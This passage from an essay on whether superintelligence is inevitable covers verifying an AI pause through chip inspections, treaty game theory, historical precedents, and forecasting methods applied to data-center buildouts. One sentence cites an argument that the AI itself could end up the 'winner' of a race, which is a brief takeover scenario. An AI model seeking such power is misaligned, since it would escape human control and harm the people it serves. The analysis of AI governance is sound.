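Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If training became six times as efficient each year, then in about two and a half years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, using interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Both facts should help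 inspectors. But the paper predicts that AI will automate much of the research, after which watching the experts would reveal less.

Inspections can also expose military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying limits on superintelligence because satellites can see the enormous data centers it would require. That seems too optimistic, because satellites can show that a data center is running but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a model. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, which governments will find harder to accept than satellite monitoring.

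Katzke and Futerman argue that in an assurance game, verification can work without catching every violation. It only has to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. The more both sides fear a race, the less confidence they need.

Even a well-monitored pause may get harder to keep. Gan applies this to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the level at which the frontier was paused sooner, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over two years. Both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice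 as much, the agreement fails from the start.

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. But Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, whereas the world's total recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow that growth further. The durations are therefore rough estimates, but the advice to negotiate over chip factories as well as training runs seems sound.

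Nobody can verify restraint today, though it may become possible. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and colleagues rely more on history than on game theory. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

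These cases are good evidence that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention. If Bell had given up, the world would probably have had Gray's telephone. But the cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone able to make something agrees not to, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. A list of inventions also leaves out anything people decided not to invent.

In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic defense of technological determinism, the view that technology develops in a set order and shapes society. But he thought determinism fits best in periods when markets have set technical change loose and society has few means of guiding it. Kulveit makes a related objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, arguing that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity, though poorly coordinated now,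 will become better at acting together.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, offered a middle position he called technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but it becomes harder to redirect as it acquires factories, staff, investors and habits. AI has gained this kind of momentum through its data centers and contracts. But if past decisions created that momentum, the outcome wasn't settled before people made them.

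Technological determinism is least reliable at predicting the form a technology will take. American kitchens have electric refrigerators instead of gas ones because of the power industry's influence over consumers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilizations arrived at independently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but they had no draft animals and never built carts.

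*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats the main debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about technological change. That is partly right, but the debates also depend a good deal on whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing, which is an engineering question.

### Technologies that people gave up

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider not building it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for past cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others.

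Human cloning is one of the clearest counterexamples. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, yet 30 years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept the counterexample but reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. The reply is fair, since a government that expects an advantage from AI within a few years is much more tempted to pursue it.

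Countries have also largely stopped making chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Nearly every government joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes, whereas superintelligence has no obvious one, and anyone could check compliance by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run.

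The Soviet biological weapons program is the standard warning that a country may secretly break a ban. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and both countries joined the 1972 convention that banned them but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

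The Soviet program shows how long a state can cheat when nobody inspects. Yet the United States kept its promise throughout and suffered no decisive defeat, because it could rely on its nuclear weapons. Jervis argued that states cooperate more easily when they can survive being cheated. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a country that kept its word while a rival cheated might not recover.

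Barnett and colleagues prefer the example of nuclear weapons, which offered a large and immediate advantage. Only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them, so treaties and alliances have probably limited their spread, but nobody stopped the first bomb from being built. It is hard to find a case in which rivals jointly gave up a technology that each expected to decide the balance of power. History therefore shows that people can refuse a profitable technology, but it is weak evidence that rivals would refuse advanced AI.

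### Who gains from "inevitable"

Forecasting a race can help cause one. Suppose Country A believes the 20% table and thinks B is 50% likely to pause, in which case A should pause too. If speeches about an unstoppable race lower that estimate to 40%, A should build, and B should respond by building as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would change nothing, because both countries would build anyway.

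Some people who call AI inevitable stand to benefit if others believe it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable" at their company. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals, and such measures would also benefit Meta. MIT Technology Review points out that prophets of technology earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences take comfort in thinking the future is already decided. The belief can also ease an engineer's conscience, because work that someone else would have done anyway feels less like a choice.

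None of this makes the argument wrong, and its critics have interests too. Drago, whose *Technocalvinism* attacks the Mechanize essay, also co-founded a company, and campaigners for a halt need people to believe that a halt is possible.

Denying that there is a race can be just as misleading. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently determined to reach superintelligence first. They may be right about its government, but in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies are plainly also competing with one another.

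A government that dismissed this argument might pause without arranging inspections. If its rival then built, its payoff would be −26 instead of −18. Even a sincere promise from the rival would not be enough because, as Jervis observed, leaders can't bind their successors. In an assurance game, the sensible offer is to pause if the other side also pauses and lets inspectors confirm it.

### Whether, when, who and in what form

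Somebody will almost certainly build AI more capable than today's, whatever any one company decides. Superintelligence is less certain, but if it is technically possible, competition makes it likely and very hard for one country to prevent. The United States and China could still prevent it together, because they could control most of the chips and put heavy pressure on everyone else. Such a joint decision looks unlikely at present, but what governments want could change faster than the supply of chips.

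The arrival date of advanced AI is more flexible than the race argument suggests. One company may shift it by days or weeks, as with Anthropic's recent delay. An American pause might shift it by six months to a year, and a verified agreement with China might shift it by several years if it also covered chip production. If people use that time for safety research, the delay may determine whether they can control the AI they build.

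Competition does little to determine who will build advanced AI. One bad training run or a change in export rules could erase a six-month lead. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the winner may be the AI itself, in which case it hardly matters which country finished first.

The form advanced AI will take is the most open question. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a human cleaner. Cost will push companies in that direction, but it doesn't determine whether developers publish their models' weights, how closely people supervise the machines, or which jobs the law reserves for humans. A government can decide much of this in its own market without waiting for a rival to agree.

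## How to test a claim of inevitability

People made confident predictions about oil, nuclear power and telecommunications long enough ago to check the results now. Each prediction had physical commitments behind it, such as reactor orders or buried cable, and came from people who knew their industry well.

### An oil market that only a depression could weaken

In the early 1970s, Shell's planners concluded that the oil market would come to favor sellers, with almost no spare production capacity left. They thought Gulf producers might corner the world energy market for perhaps 10 to 15 years. According to Wack, they believed only something close to a lasting worldwide depression could keep prices from rising substantially.

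Oil prices did rise, from about $3 a barrel in mid-1973 to about $12 in early 1974 and more than $35 in 1980. Then the sellers' market collapsed without a depression. World oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, and the price dropped below $15 in 1986. There was a severe recession in the early 1980s, but the world economy was still much larger in 1986 than in 1973.

High prices had given people a reason to use less oil and to look for it elsewhere. Drivers bought smaller cars, utilities switched to coal and nuclear power, and oil companies drilled in Alaska and the North Sea. Shell's planners had considered alternative fuels and judged that even a wartime crash program could not deliver any before the 1980s. Their estimate was good, but it also meant that the producers' power might not last much beyond then. That power lasted about 12 years, within the planners' range.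 The planners were right that prices would rise, but anyone who still thought in 1985 that only a depression could lower them was ignoring substitutes.

Another major oil company did worse with its 1978 forecast of world oil demand. Wack's chart shows that actual demand in 1984 was far below the bottom of the company's forecast range. Presumably even the low forecast assumed that demand would keep growing, and a range gives little protection if both ends depend on the same mistaken assumption.

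### Reactors that utilities ordered and then canceled

American utilities had ordered 251 nuclear reactors by the end of 1982 and canceled 100 of them, which made up 45% of the total capacity, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The count leaves out plants that utilities had only announced, and also those for which they had only applied for a construction permit, because the $125,000 fee committed them to very little. A utility that ordered a reactor had to pay cancellation fees if it changed its mind.

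| What the utility had done before canceling | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Ordered the reactor | 100 |
| Applied for a construction permit | 71 |
| Received a permit or limited permission to start work | 30 |
| Started construction | 18 |

The utilities had treated a forecast of demand as a fact. Between 1966 and 1972, they expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, but by 1982 the regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2%. If demand grows by 3% a year instead of 7%, it rises by 34% in a decade instead of 97%, so a utility needs only about a third as much new capacity. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, and trouble raising money contributed to 44 of them.

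The utilities had spent about $10 billion on the canceled reactors. Regulators usually let a utility recover its spending from customers over several years, and it could also deduct the loss from its taxes. With the most common recovery period, ten years, investors bore only about a third of the cost. Canceling was therefore much cheaper for the utilities than the total loss suggests.

The Energy Information Administration listed another 13 reactors as at risk of cancellation, assuming that utilities would finish only those more than 20% complete at the end of 1981. Utilities eventually canceled 11 of the 13. But the rule overestimated how many of the reactors past 20% would be finished. The owner of the Midland plant in Michigan abandoned it in 1984, when it was about 85% complete, and the site later became a gas-fired power plant.

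The history of nuclear reactors is a reason for caution about relying on the near-perfect completion record of American data centers under construction. A reactor could take a decade to license and build, which left plenty of time for demand to change. A data center usually takes about two years, so it faces less of this risk, but the longest projects face more than the average suggests.

### Cable that lay unused

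Telecom companies finished laying their fiber-optic cable, but most of it then sat idle. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that 95% of the lines were unused, and The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) gave the same estimate seven months later.

Cable makers disputed such figures. A related claim was that companies were using only 3% of their active capacity. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traced it to a March 2001 Merrill Lynch study. The 3% was an average, so it hid the busiest periods, and Merrill Lynch later put the figure for 2002 at 10.7%. Channel Futures (2001) reported that a survey of 22 routes between American cities found about 150 of the average route's 690 fibers, or 22%, in use. These figures measure different things, but all suggest that most of the cable was idle.

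Part of the mistake was about demand. Telecom executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it about 2,000-fold in three years. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling every year, which gives only an eightfold increase over the same period.

Better electronics also let companies send more data through existing cable instead of laying more. The Seattle Times reported that a pair of glass strands could carry television to 10 million homes and that new equipment might raise this to 2 billion within a few years. Prices fell quickly. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001.

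The industry had more than 60 bankruptcies and laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the following decade, according to Communications of the ACM. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that companies were starting to use the idle cable. In 2011, companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States, the most since 2000. Forecasters could safely have predicted that the cable would exist, but not that it would soon earn back its cost. Owners of idle AI chips could not wait as long, because a chip loses much of its value within a few years.

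### Why outcomes look inevitable and plans look reliable

These stories are easier to understand now than they were at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those he told the British had won gave it 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also rated the outcome they had heard as more likely, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

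People can partly correct for hindsight bias when asked to. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants rated the actual outcome 59% likely on average when told to judge with hindsight, then 49% when asked to judge with foresight.

Not everyone sees past events as inevitable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5 points after they learned the outcome, but their memories of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points toward that outcome. Forecasters should therefore write down their predictions rather than rely on memory.

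People make a related error when they plan. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone. Kahneman had seen it in a team he worked with on a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After they made their estimate, one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

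Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea in 1994 on 37 students who were writing theses. On average, they expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but the students took 56.

Large construction projects have a similar record. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine out of ten went over budget, by an average of 28% across all projects and 45% for rail. In a later study of 27 rail projects, the lines carried only about half as many passengers as their planners had forecast. Flyvbjerg thinks promoters often get these numbers wrong on purpose, to win approval. Whether or not the errors are deliberate, a forecaster should start from what happened to similar projects and only then consider how the current one differs.

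Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates how much of the power planned for more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 MW will be in use. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the campuses, and half of those to reach their planned power, which gives an estimate of 25%. That is probably too low, because a campus that falls short can still use a lot of power. If the other half of the completed campuses reached 50% of their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5%.

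### Seven questions

These cases suggest a test that anyone can apply to a claim about AI, in this order:

1. What exactly will happen, and by what date? Without a date, nobody can ever show that the claim was wrong.
2. What physical process or legal duty will bring it about? If the only support is a trend, the outcome may be likely but it isn't locked in.
3. What stage has it reached, and how often do similar cases finish from there?
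4. Who could stop it, what would stopping cost them, and until when could they do it?
5. Could people get the same benefit some other way?
6. Does the claim hold in every scenario worth taking seriously, including one in which demand disappoints?
7. What would an observer notice first if the claim were failing?

The sixth question is the easiest to answer carelessly, because forecasts tend to be accurate until conditions change. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

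Claims that need several things to go right also deserve suspicion. One of Shell's optimistic scenarios required large discoveries in every major oil province at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance. Even with only three provinces, the chance that all would succeed is 2.7% if the outcomes are independent. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it also needed two other unlikely events.

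### Will Fairwater reach a gigawatt in 2027?

Suppose somebody claims that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is certain to reach 1 GW in 2027. The meaning of that claim depends on what counts as reaching a gigawatt. Microsoft called the campus "fully operational" in June 2026, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). At the time, the campus had one working building, with about 369 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the opening of a second building in February 2027, which would bring the total to 737 MW.

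Epoch AI normally estimates a site's total power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Under these multipliers, the two buildings would use 884 MW or 1,032 MW, and only the second figure exceeds 1,000 MW. A better version of the claim is that Epoch AI will estimate at least 1,000 MW of IT power at the campus on December 31, 2027.

Reaching that level takes more buildings, chips and electricity. Electricity may not be the main obstacle, since the regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in the area in 2026. But two buildings are not enough, and at least two more would have to open by the end of 2027. Microsoft plans nine more with a combined 1,526 MW, or about 170 MW each.

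In May 2026, crews were still leveling the ground for those nine buildings, after starting on an earlier design and replacing it. That leaves about 19 months to finish them. The median American data center takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, but Fairwater's first building took 33. Epoch AI assumes 24 months, which would put the completion of all nine in May 2028. The first two could open earlier.

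Epoch AI's record is a useful guide. In November 2025, it predicted the month in 2026 when each of five campuses would pass 1 GW of total power. The last column of the table applies the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 to Epoch AI's later estimates, including those in *AI data centers updates* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

| Campus | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | About March |
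| Colossus 2 | February | Between April and November |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | Still short in July |
| Meta Prometheus | May | Unclear |
| Stargate Abilene | July | November |

At least three of the five passed the mark by early November, but none of those three in the forecast month. The sites were only two to eight months from their expected dates when these forecasts were made, and projections further ahead can change more. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut the computing power it expects at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%. In early November it expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2,064 MW in late 2029.

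Microsoft could stop the extension on its own. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the nine buildings will cost about $58 billion, and most of that is probably for chips that Microsoft could install elsewhere. Backing out is therefore fairly cheap until the buildings are nearly finished. The second building is much harder to abandon because its shell was almost complete in May.

Microsoft also has other places to put its chips. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of the Abilene campus, and later listed Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. If the Fairwater site in Wisconsin runs late, Microsoft could send chips to Abilene instead. Predicting that Microsoft will add several hundred megawatts somewhere in 2027 is therefore safer than predicting that it will add them at Fairwater.

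If AI demand stays strong, the campus might just reach a gigawatt on time. If investors lose confidence early in 2027, Microsoft would probably finish the second building and slow the other nine, leaving the campus at 737 MW. Another redesign would have the same effect. The claim therefore fails the test, because it doesn't hold in every serious scenario.

Satellite images should give early warning of a delay. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between finishing a building's roof and starting operations, so the first two of the nine new buildings would need roofs by August 3, 2027. Steel frames appear even earlier. Workers were putting up the second building's frame in late January 2026, almost 13 months before its expected opening. At that pace, frames for the first two new buildings should be going up by about December 8, 2026. The new buildings are smaller and may go up faster, but bare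 ground in January 2027 would suggest they are behind schedule.

The claim is not locked in, and a reasonable probability for it is about 30%. If it were about total power, one more building would be enough even with the lower multiplier, and its probability would be about 50%.

### Writing a forecast that can be scored

A forecaster could write the result like this:

- There is a 90% chance that Microsoft will not announce a halt to the extension, or another redesign, by June 30, 2027.
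- If it makes no such announcement, there is a 33% chance that the campus will have at least 1,000 MW of IT power on December 31, 2027.
- If it does make one, the chance is 5%.
- Epoch AI's estimate as published on March 31, 2028, will settle the question, which leaves time for late satellite images.

The overall probability is

0.90 × 0.33 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.302

or about 30%. Splitting the forecast in this way lets a critic who expects a funding crisis dispute the 90% and still accept the 33%. Only one of the two conditional forecasts will receive a score, because the condition for the other will not have occurred.

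The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast that the campus will succeed scores 0.09 if it falls short and 0.49 if it succeeds. Someone who calls success inevitable, meaning 95% likely, scores 0.90 if the campus falls short and 0.0025 if it succeeds.

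One result proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Suppose instead that the forecaster scores ten similar claims and three come true. Saying 30% each time gives an average score of 0.21, while saying 95% gives 0.63, and lower is better. People who often call outcomes "inevitable" can keep the same kind of record.

Questions about quantities also work if they specify a date and a clear measure. FutureSearch, for example, asked how many gigawatts of data center capacity OpenAI would have in operation by December 31, 2027, and projected around 2.2 GW. A range with a stated probability would be more informative than a single number, because scorers could check how often the true figure fell inside such ranges.

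### A 2024 forecast built on constraints

In 2024 Epoch AI separately estimated four limits on the size of training runs and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the computation it thought GPT-4 had used.

| Limit | Largest feasible training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US campuses | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
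| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation (the "latency wall") | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimates have held up well so far. The researchers expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 GW of IT power in October 2026. They also calculated that a training run on trend in 2030 would need about 200 times as much power as one in 2024, or growth of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI has since found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The top of the range is still unproven, since the largest campus in Epoch AI's November ranking should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028.

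Their national forecast was probably too low. They expected American data centers to add about 50 GW between 2024 and 2030, or roughly 8 GW a year, but the projects in SynMax's test opened at about 12 GW a year.

The chip estimate also looks reasonable. The researchers estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Customers had received about 15 million by late 2025. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million by the end of 2029, and a sixth of those would be enough to meet the estimate. But nobody has ordered most of those chips yet.

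The researchers expected power to run short first and chips second. By early 2026 the main shortage had shifted from power to chips, and the packaging and memory shortages they described in 2024 were still holding back production in 2026.

Nobody has tested the limits on data and latency. Grok 4's training run was still 120 times smaller than the lowest of them.

Companies have differed in how much of this capacity they use. Grok 4 was almost exactly on the study's trend of fourfold growth a year, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell far below it. The study allowed for this by estimating what would be feasible "if pursued" and leaving the investment decision to the companies. Its figure for 2030 is still a plausible upper limit, but it never set a minimum for what companies would do.
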